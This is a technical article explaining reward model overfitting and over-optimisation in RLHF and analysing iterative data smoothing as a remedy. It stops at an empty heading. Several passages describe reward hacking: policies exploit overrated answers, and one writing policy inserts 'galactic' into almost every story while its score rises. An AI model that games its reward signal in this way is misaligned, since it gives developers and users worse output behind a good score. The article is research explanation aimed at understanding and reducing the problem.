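# Reward model overfitting and over-optimisation in RLHF, and data smoothing as a remedy

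## How a reward model is trained and then optimised

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later used it for summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, with which OpenAI extended the method to general instructions. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

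The reward model is the network that scores answers, and the policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. The reward model's error on comparisons outside its training data often starts to rise after one or two passes over the data, and a policy that is optimised too far against the reward model ends up giving worse answers. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) traced both problems to a weakness in how reward models learn from unevenly collected comparisons. Their method gradually replaces the recorded human choices with the reward model's own softened predictions during training.

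Most reinforcement learning for language models now uses rewards that a program can check, such as a final answer in mathematics or a unit test in code. Developers still use learned reward models for tasks where no such check exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses them for clinical counselling and creative writing. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's eight-stage training recipe, which puts RLHF last because the policy can game a preference reward more easily than the other rewards.

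### From comparisons to a score

The InstructGPT pipeline is still a good guide to the steps. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model is the reference policy, the starting point for the later steps. Labellers then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Most of the answers came from policies trained only by imitation, and a minority came from policies already optimised against an earlier reward model. The comparisons therefore mostly cover the sort of answer the reference policy tends to write.

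To make the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and had the network output a single number instead, a score r for a given prompt and answer. The labellers only chose between answers and never scored them, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices.

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that answer a beats answer b with probability

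P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

If *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so a labeller should choose *a* 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller chooses *a*.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because labellers never compare answers to different prompts, the reward model could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing its predictions. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the example answers written by labellers averaged zero.

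The rule is also an assumption about people's preferences. It gives every answer one number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a.

The training loss follows from the rule in a few steps. For comparison i, let p_i be the probability that the reward model gives to a winning, and let the label y_i be 1 if the labeller chose a and 0 if the labeller chose b. The probability of the recorded choice is then p_i when y_i is 1, and 1 − p_i when y_i is 0. Treat the comparisons as independent and multiply these probabilities together, and the result is the likelihood of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm, reversing the sign and averaging over n comparisons gives the cross-entropy loss:

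L = −(1/n) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ].

The scores that minimise this loss are the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the pair with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose a and 1.31 if the labeller chose b. Equal scores would give 0.69 either way. A confident prediction therefore raises the loss more when it is wrong than it lowers it when it is right.

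A label of exactly 0 or 1 is a hard label. The same formula also accepts soft labels, which lie between 0 and 1. For example, if 73 of 100 labellers chose a, the label could be 0.73. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is p − y, so training stops changing the gap once the predicted probability p equals the label y. With a soft label of 0.73, this happens at a gap of about 1. With a single hard label of 1, it never happens because p is below 1 at every finite gap, so each further training step widens the gap slightly.

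Hard labels also don't record how much people disagree. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a figure unrelated to the 73% above. As a rough estimate, if every pair had the same reward gap and labellers chose independently, this rate would mean that each labeller picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Roughly one hard label in six would then favour the worse answer.

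### Two ways to optimise against the score

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy while the reward model stays fixed. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The 2026 work on counselling, fiction and Amazon's recipe uses a related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and credits each answer with its score minus the group's average. Any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore cancels out.

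Left to itself, this process moves the policy towards high scores wherever they lie, including towards text unlike anything the labellers compared. The standard restraint is a penalty on distance from the reference policy. Training maximises

(average reward) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute the divergence, sample answers from the new policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under π₀, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical policies are 0 nats apart. A small λ means a heavy penalty and a large λ a light one. (Many papers write the penalty's coefficient as β, which is 1/λ here.)

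This objective has an exact solution. As Zhu and colleagues write it for a single prompt, the best policy gives answer a the probability

π_λ(a) = π₀(a) exp(λ r(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which then becomes (1/λ) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ)]. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the maximum. The formula describes a training run that has fully converged, which real runs seldom do, but it shows the direction in which they head.

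A single wrong score can greatly distort the optimal policy when λ is large. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3 points above all the others, which tie. The optimal policy gives this answer about 2% of the time at λ = 1, 29% at λ = 2, and over 99.9% at λ = 5.

Best-of-n sampling is simpler and changes no weights. The reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The answers that survive this selection follow a new distribution, which counts as an optimised policy, and its distance from the reference policy has a formula:

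KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived from the ranks of the answers alone, provided that ties are rare. Each possible answer has a rank u, the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores below it. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula. The divergence is 0.6 nats at n = 4, 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so even n = 60,000, the largest n in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), gives only about 10 nats. Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

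### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Reward overfitting occurs when a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons rises while its loss on the training data still falls. The unseen comparisons have similar prompts to the training data, answers from the same policies and labels from the same pool of labellers, so the loss rises because the model has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. This is why reward models are commonly trained for a single epoch (one full pass over the data).

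Over-optimisation happens later, during policy training, when further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward. The policy learns to produce answers that score well, and an answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder the optimisation, the more overrated answers influence the policy. In the creative-writing experiment of Baldo and colleagues, the reward model's score kept climbing while the policy's result on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

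Whether overfitting and over-optimisation are separate failures is debatable. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, distinguishes them sharply: overfitting is a failure to generalise, whereas in over-optimisation the policy does improve on the proxy, even on held-out prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. This describes the policy fairly but fits the reward model less well, because a reward model that overrates strange new answers has also failed to generalise, though to a different population of answers. The same lecture lists overfitting of the reward model to its training set among the causes of over-optimisation, crediting the point to John Schulman, one of the researchers behind PPO.

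How much overfitting contributes to over-optimisation matters in practice. If most of the errors that a policy exploits come from overfitting to noisy labels, better labels should remove much of both problems. But if most of those errors are on answers that no labeller compared, a reward model could predict held-out comparisons very well and still be a poor training signal for the policy.

### Standing in for the truth with a gold model

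Overfitting is easy to detect by testing the reward model on comparisons kept out of training. Over-optimisation is much harder to measure, because someone has to judge the policy's new answers by the true standard at many points during optimisation. The differences between those points are often small, so detecting them would take many human judgements, which are expensive.

To avoid the cost of human labelling, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and they treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy alone, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with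 both models. Running both models was enough to measure the gap between proxy and gold reward at any point, so they could plot the first detailed curves of true reward rising and then falling.

The researchers used hard labels, which always marked the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the difference. They also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's probabilities, but found the results noisier. Hard labels don't show how close a comparison was, which leaves the proxies' scores on the wrong scale, so the researchers then rescaled each proxy to fit a validation set of soft labels. Because scores have no natural zero, they also shifted every reward model so that the initial policy averaged 0.

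A weakness of this method is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. If it shares a fault with the smaller models, such as a bias towards long answers, the experiment will count exploitation of that fault as real improvement. Lambert warns in his lecture that real reward models diverge from the truth somewhat differently. He also describes an alternative in which Anthropic researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. This keeps real human labels in the experiment, but any bias common to all the labellers ends up in both models. An outside benchmark, as in the creative-writing experiment, is more independent of the reward model, but it may measure something the labellers did not have in mind.

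The deterministic labels are the most important of these details for judging how far overfitting causes over-optimisation. They always favour the answer that the gold model scores higher, so they never contradict each other, whereas human labellers disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. Experiments that use them therefore show over-optimisation on much cleaner data than a real labelling project produces.

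## Why reward models are usually trained for only one epoch

Most developers train a reward model on each comparison only once. In the best-known early example, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch, in batches of 64 prompts. Raising or lowering the learning rate by as much as half made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered a great deal. When trained for more than one epoch, the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly rose. The validation prompts came from users who had contributed nothing to the training set.

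A reward model can overfit within one epoch if the same answers appear in many comparisons. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer takes part in eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts into one dataset, the model updated its weights on the same answer up to eight times at different points in the epoch, and it overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, so that a whole ranking contributed to a single update. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each answer once instead of once for every pair it appeared in. Validation loss and accuracy both improved considerably.

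However, validation loss alone can be misleading. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to imitate example answers, and it also began to overfit by this measure after one epoch. They trained it for 16 epochs anyway, and the extra epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings of its answers.

### Loss and accuracy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the labeller chose. The cross-entropy loss also depends on how far apart the two scores are, so loss and accuracy can move in different directions.

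Suppose that 70% of labellers prefer answer a to answer b. A reward model that predicts 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.61, which is the lowest possible. A model that predicts 99% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.39. Both models rank a above b, so both agree with 70% of the labels. The table gives the same calculation for other reward gaps.

| Reward gap, r(a) − r(b) | Predicted chance that a wins | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
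|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 30% | 0.95 | 30% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% (a guess) |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 1.7 | 85% | 0.68 | 70% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1.39 | 70% |

Doubling the gap from its correct value of 0.85 to 1.7 removes nearly all of the model's advantage in loss over a coin toss. Once the predicted probability passes about 86%, the loss is higher than a coin toss would give, although the ranking is still right. A model that slightly favours the wrong answer has a lower loss than one that gives the right answer a 99% probability.

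A rise in validation loss can therefore mean that the gaps have grown too large, that the model ranks more pairs wrongly, or both. The first problem is easier to fix. If every gap is too large by the same factor, a developer can estimate that factor from held-out comparisons and divide all the scores by it. This does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot correct wrong rankings, and best-of-n sampling picks the same answer with or without it. In training with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty, so the developer can compensate by doubling that weight.

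A language model trained on ordinary text can keep improving on benchmarks after its validation loss starts to rise. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this for a conventional 1-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiple-choice benchmarks test whether a model gives the right option a higher probability than the others, and the gap between those probabilities kept growing. The paper's tentative explanation is that repetition made the model overconfident about some passages, which greatly increased the loss wherever it was wrong. Reward models learn a different task from far noisier data, so they may not show the same pattern.

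### What changes after the first epoch

The most detailed training curves for reward models come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and kept a tenth of the data for validation. During the first epoch, performance on the training and validation sets improved at almost the same rate. In later epochs, training performance kept improving, while validation performance stalled and then declined somewhat.

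Some of this divergence is inevitable. During the first epoch, the model predicts each comparison before training on it, so the training loss also measures performance on new data. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already seen every label, so its training loss partly reflects memory. The widening gap between the curves is therefore a sign of memorisation, and only worse performance on the validation set is evidence of harm.

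In a further experiment by Wang and colleagues, performance on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 training steps, just before the end of the first epoch, and then declined. Each step used 32 of the roughly 153,000 training comparisons, so an epoch took about 4,800 steps.

The same work describes a pattern it calls reward inflation. At around 5,000 and 10,000 steps, close to the ends of the first and second epochs, the scores of chosen and rejected answers rose noticeably together, while the average gap between them stayed much the same. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so a shared rise is harmless in itself and cannot explain why the training loss kept falling. The gaps of individual training pairs must therefore still have been changing.

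By about 10,000 steps, most of the model's predicted probabilities on both training and validation pairs were close to 0 or 1. Many of the reward gaps between chosen and rejected answers had therefore become large, some in favour of the chosen answer and some in favour of the rejected one. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but large gaps in favour of the rejected answer add heavily to the validation loss.

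Wang and colleagues also point out that the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlap heavily, which they take as a sign that the model hardly distinguishes them. This is weaker evidence because scores for different prompts have no common zero, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still produce overlapping distributions.

Mislabelled comparisons could explain the decline in accuracy. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the difference between the scores they gave the two answers in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the answer that the labeller had rejected scored higher on average, even though all ten models had trained on that label. Many of these labels were probably wrong, since GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the models' scores most strongly contradicted it.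 A briefly trained reward model can therefore learn the general pattern without fitting every wrong label, but it may fit those labels too if it is trained for more epochs.

Wang and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation. When they trained only on the pairs with the largest average gaps and left out the apparently mislabelled ones, validation accuracy did not fall with longer training. The test is imperfect because selecting pairs this way also removes difficult comparisons.

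Cleaner labels did not prevent overconfidence, though. On the tenth of the data with the largest average gaps, the training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose. When the researchers reversed the labels of the tenth with the lowest average gaps, most of which they considered wrong, the predictions reached the extremes after about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000, because there were fewer contradictory labels to limit the gaps. These results all come from one dataset and one model size, but they suggest that wrong labels damage the ranking, while hard labels and enough repetition are sufficient to cause overconfidence.

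### Reward models trained for longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that training reward models for five epochs did not significantly reduce their accuracy on held-out comparisons. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons. They normally stopped when held-out accuracy no longer improved, usually after one or two epochs, but also ran five epochs to study how predictions develop during training.

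Their measurements suggest why. For most training pairs, the reward gap stayed close to zero from the second epoch to the fifth, so five epochs were not enough for the model to fit most of its training labels, let alone memorise them. The model made confident predictions for only a minority of pairs, and these, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

This result does not rule out some deterioration. One of the three evaluation sets had only 1,600 comparisons, and the standard reward model was right on 61.5% of them, so the standard error was about 1.2 percentage points and a slight fall could go unnoticed. The result also covers only accuracy, which would not change if the model merely became overconfident.

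The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for its main experiments. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to a weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. At the paper's setting, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. This restriction gives the model less freedom to memorise individual comparisons.

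Yang and colleagues held back 1% of their training data to choose the number of epochs. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in a third, so they trained for two. They trained for only one epoch when fine-tuning all the weights, which they describe as more prone to overfitting. They also used a fifth of the learning rate and batches 32 times as large for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two set-ups does not isolate the effect of LoRA. But Singhal and colleagues also used LoRA, which may help to explain why their five epochs of training did so little harm.

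Some experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained very small reward models, with 44 million parameters, for five epochs rather than the usual one, on labels without added noise. The models' validation losses differed only slightly, and the differences did not predict which models a policy would exploit.

The strongest challenge to the one-epoch rule comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper's benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. The researchers observe that some developers train reward models for several epochs without publishing the experiments behind that choice. They trained their own reward models with different starting models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs, then picked the highest-scoring run for each of 18 combinations of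 starting model and dataset. Eight of those 18 runs used two epochs.

If a second epoch reliably damaged ranking, two-epoch models would seldom perform best. But the count covers only the winners of a search, so it does not show that a second epoch helps on average. The benchmark is also largely insensitive to overconfidence, because five of its six parts measure only accuracy. The sixth, which has questions with several correct answers, also compares the sizes of reward gaps. Malik and colleagues found no inherent harm to policies trained with multi-epoch reward models either, though a policy's final quality depends on much besides the number of epochs.

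Researchers still usually train reward models for only one epoch. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, updating all the weights in a single pass. They split the 600 answers to each prompt into 300 separate pairs, so that no sampled answer appeared in more than one comparison, and kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch. This avoids the repetition that caused InstructGPT's reward model to overfit within its first epoch.

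### Overconfidence or worse ranking?

The evidence for overconfidence is the stronger of the two. Training on hard labels keeps widening the reward gap however confident the model already is, so repeated training should produce extreme predictions. Wang and colleagues found that it did, even after they had corrected many of the labels. Ouyang and colleagues saw validation loss rise with extra epochs, which is also consistent with overconfidence, although some of the rise could also come from lower accuracy.

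Ranking sometimes gets worse too, but less consistently. InstructGPT's reward model became less accurate when the same answers were repeated within an epoch, and Wang and colleagues saw a decline after the first pass over a noisy dataset. But Singhal and colleagues found no significant fall after five epochs, and two-epoch models did well on RewardBench 2. The most likely explanation is that extra epochs harm ranking when the model can memorise its data and many of the labels are wrong. None of these experiments varied both conditions together, so this is a conjecture.

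One epoch is therefore a sensible default for full fine-tuning on human labels, and a developer who tracks accuracy as well as loss can check whether a second is worthwhile. Its weakness is that training stops at the same point for every comparison, whether the data contain thousands of similar answers or only one.

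## How rarely compared answers get extreme rewards

Preference data cover some kinds of answer thousands of times and others hardly at all. Zhu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training on such uneven data causes both reward overfitting and over-optimisation. When the data contain many comparisons of the same two answers, the loss is lowest near the true gap between their rewards. When there is only one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so full training drives the gap towards infinity in favour of whichever answer the labeller happened to choose. Zhu and colleagues call this the root cause of both failures in their preprint, but in the published version they say only that they analyse potential reasons.

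### A choice among three options

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a multi-armed bandit, a simple model of decision-making. Their version has one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers, each with a true reward. The reward model is a table with one adjustable number per answer, and the policy is a set of probabilities for choosing among the answers.

The paper's example has three options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have true rewards of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula gives option 1 a 73% chance of beating either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2 but only one comparison between options 1 and 3.

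Suppose that option 1 wins 731 of the 1,000 comparisons, which is typical, but loses its single comparison with option 3. Summed over the dataset, the cross-entropy loss is

731 log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + 269 log(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)) + log(1 + exp(r₁ − r₃)).

The terms with 731 and 269 depend only on the gap between options 1 and 2. Their sum is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed win rate, which gives a gap of log(731/269), or 1.00. Chance variation in the 1,000 results has little effect on this gap, whose standard error is about 0.07.

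Only the last term contains r₃, so raising r₃ does not worsen the fit to the other 1,000 comparisons. Because the last term comes from a single hard label, it keeps falling as option 3's lead grows, to 0.007 at a lead of 5 and 0.00005 at a lead of 10. Fully minimising the loss therefore sends option 3's reward to infinity.

Option 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning its single comparison with option 1. If it loses, its reward goes to minus infinity. The model then ranks the two options correctly, but predicts that option 3 will never beat option 1, when it would do so 27% of the time.

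If option 3 has an infinite reward, the policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses it and gets a true reward of 0. A policy that chose at random would average 1/3. A KL penalty does not help, because an infinite reward gap outweighs a penalty of any finite strength, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

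Statisticians have long known when Bradley-Terry estimates become infinite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, build on a condition that Ford published in 1957. All the estimates are finite unless the options can be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. In the example, option 3 can form one group and options 1 and 2 the other. Only one comparison connects these groups, so whichever group won it has won every comparison between them. Options 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, which keeps the gap between them finite. Estimates can therefore be infinite even when comparisons link all the options, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also notes.

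### How much more data would help

The problem disappears if the data contain enough comparisons of every option. Theorem 2.1 of Zhu and colleagues restates the standard result that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent. The estimated rewards converge to the true ones as the dataset grows, provided that each pair's share of the data stays fixed and a chain of comparisons links all the options.

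A few extra comparisons make an infinite gap unlikely, but wrong rankings become rare more slowly. The table gives the chance of each for options 1 and 3, whose true reward gap is 1.

| Comparisons of options 1 and 3 | Chance that one option wins them all (infinite gap) | Chance that option 3 wins most of them (wrong ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 21% | 12% |
| 11 | 3% | 5% |

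A larger dataset does not guarantee these extra comparisons, because it may also contain more kinds of rare answer. Theorem 2.2 covers this case by making the rare pair less likely as the dataset grows. Each of the n comparisons involves options 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and options 1 and 2 otherwise, so the dataset contains one comparison with option 3 on average, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any n above 500, with probability at least 0.09, the reward model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount.

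The figure of 0.09 comes from multiplying two probabilities. The chance that exactly one of the n comparisons involves option 3 is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is close to 1/e, or 0.368, and never below 0.36. The chance that option 3 wins that comparison is 0.269, which the proof rounds down to 0.26. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.26 gives about 0.094.

Corollary 2.3 shows that, in the same example, a policy that maximises the learned reward without a KL penalty always chooses option 3 with probability at least 0.09. Its true reward is then 1 below that of the best policy, the largest possible shortfall.

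Both bounds are conservative. Option 3 wins every comparison it takes part in, whether one or several, about 11% of the time. The expected loss also becomes infinite when option 1 wins them all, and the chance that one of the two options wins them all is about 51%. Additional rare options increase the danger to the policy, because a single overrated option is enough to mislead it. If ten poor options are each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

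The example also suggests that over-optimisation can be severe when overfitting is barely visible. If training stops when option 3 leads option 1 by 10 points, the expected loss on new comparisons of these two options is about 7.3, compared with 0.58 for the true rewards. But only 1 in 1,001 comparisons is between these two options, so the average loss rises by less than 0.01. Yet a policy that starts with equal probabilities and optimises this reward at λ = 1 chooses option 3 more than 99.99% of the time. The validation loss rises noticeably only if many comparisons have the same problem at once.

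### Why stopping early helps

Theorem 3.1 explains why brief training avoids the worst of this. Before training, all the options have equal rewards, so the model gives each side of every comparison a 50% chance. The slope of the loss, p − y, then has the same size, 0.5, for every comparison. In one gradient step on the whole dataset, each comparison therefore raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same fixed amount. Adding up the comparisons gives

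r(a) = α × (wins of a − losses of a),

where α is the step size with constant factors absorbed into it.

When the single comparison has the wrong result, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, so it scores 461 (times α). Option 2 has 269 wins and 731 losses, so it scores −462. Option 3 has one win and scores 1. The policy now correctly prefers option 1, because one mistaken label changes a reward by one unit, while a consistent pattern over 1,000 comparisons changes it by hundreds.

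However, early stopping leaves option 3's reward near its starting value rather than estimating it. If the step is just large enough to put options 1 and 2 the correct distance apart, their rewards are about 0.5 and −0.5, and option 3's is 0.001. Option 3 therefore ranks well above option 2, although their true rewards are equal. This does no harm as long as some well-tested option scores clearly above the starting value.

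A single step also favours options that labellers compare often. An option that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores 200, while one that wins 90 of 100 scores 80. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rewards after one step may still be far from the true rewards. Their method, iterative data smoothing, trains for longer but softens the labels as it goes, so rare comparisons have less time to produce large gaps in reward.

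The theorem describes one step on the whole dataset, whereas an epoch of real training usually contains thousands of smaller steps. Using smaller steps makes little difference in the three-option example. If the model updates after every comparison with a learning rate of 0.01, options 1 and 2 are almost the correct distance apart by the end of the first epoch, and option 3 has moved by less than 0.01. Option 3 needs about 60 epochs to overtake option 1 and about 10,000 to lead it by 5 points, because each update becomes smaller as the prediction approaches the label.

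Real reward models often deteriorate after one or two epochs, far sooner than this calculation suggests. The bandit therefore shows which way extra training pushes the rewards, but not how quickly. One likely reason for the faster decline is that many of a neural network's weights affect the same score, so a single update can change its prediction for a comparison much more than an update to one entry in a table.

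### What "rarely compared" means in real data

The three-option example depends on the contrast between 1,000 comparisons of one pair and a single comparison of another. Real preference data contain almost no such contrast between individual answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that a typical dataset compares each answer with just one other, so N answers give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole chatbots by users' votes, easily met this requirement, with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model.

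Rankings do not solve the problem either. The top answer in a labeller's ranking wins all its comparisons, so by Ford's condition its reward would be infinite if each answer's reward were fitted separately.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy has an implicit reward, based on how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference policy does. If no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer has its own parameter, the gap in implicit reward between the two answers in every pair grows towards infinity as training continues. They argue that these conditions are more realistic than they may seem, because most pairs have only one or a few labels and the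 policy has billions of parameters.

If the bandit example applied literally, every answer in a preference dataset would be like option 3, with no well-tested answers for comparison, and the reward model could predict nothing about new answers. Real reward models predict unseen comparisons better than chance, so they must use features that different answers share, and "rarely compared" must describe those features rather than whole answers.

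In practice, a language model represents each prompt and answer as an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the reward model computes its score from that list. Sun and colleagues prove a counterpart to Theorem 2.1 for this case. If the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, a suitable network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The researchers cap the error that any one comparison can contribute, because it can otherwise be infinite.

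An earlier paper defines coverage in terms of features: Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the training pairs) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C depends on the permitted range of rewards. The average error therefore shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. But if a feature distinguishes the answers in only one of the n pairs, that pair contributes just 1/n of the average squared error. The bound then allows an error on that pair as large as C√(d + log(1/δ)), which does not shrink with more data.

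Shared features let a reward model learn from sparse comparisons, but they also let one bad label affect many answers. If only one of 10,000 comparisons pits an answer in verse against one in prose, and the labeller mistakenly prefers the verse, the weight on verse behaves like option 3's reward. The mistake can spread much further than in the bandit, because the reward model will overrate verse in answers to every prompt.

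The 2023 paper also proves that the failure can occur with finite rewards. Its Theorem 3.9 describes a problem with four options and limits the size of the feature weights, which keeps all the rewards finite. For every dataset size above one, the policy trained on the maximum likelihood estimate still falls at least 0.1 short of the best reward on average. Capping the rewards in the three-option example would likewise leave option 3 with the highest reward whenever it won its only comparison.

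Measuring coverage in a large network is harder, because its features are not fixed in advance. In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues estimate how reliable a score is from the reward model's last-layer embeddings. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) proposes that some parts of the network specialise in rare kinds of preference, receive little training signal and become overconfident.

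### Overfitting without uneven coverage

Overfitting can occur without uneven coverage. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression with noisy labels and at least as many features as training examples. This is relevant because a reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between answers' features. With so many features, the model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and further training keeps enlarging the weights. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new data then goes to infinity, even if the data cover all the features evenly.

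They also prove that stopping at the right time brings the loss close to its minimum, and the predicted probabilities close to the true ones, as the dataset grows. In a simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the loss and the error rate on new data were both low with suitable early stopping, and both rose once the model fitted all its training labels. For some problems of this kind, any model that fits every label needs exponentially many examples to approach the lowest possible error rate, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. Long training can therefore damage the ranking as well as make the model overconfident.

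These results apply to linear models with normally distributed features. The ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which a developer does not know, so a developer can only approximate that time with a validation set. Still, the results suggest that the 1,000-to-1 imbalance in the bandit is an especially clear case of a more general problem, in which a model has too few comparisons for the number of things it can learn.

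Infinite rewards are a limit that real training does not reach. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models usually end up underfitted, with finite reward gaps even where all the recorded preferences favour the same answer. They consider this an important reason why RLHF may be more robust than DPO in practice. The harm done by rare comparisons therefore depends on how close training gets to the limit.

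### Random error and systematic bias

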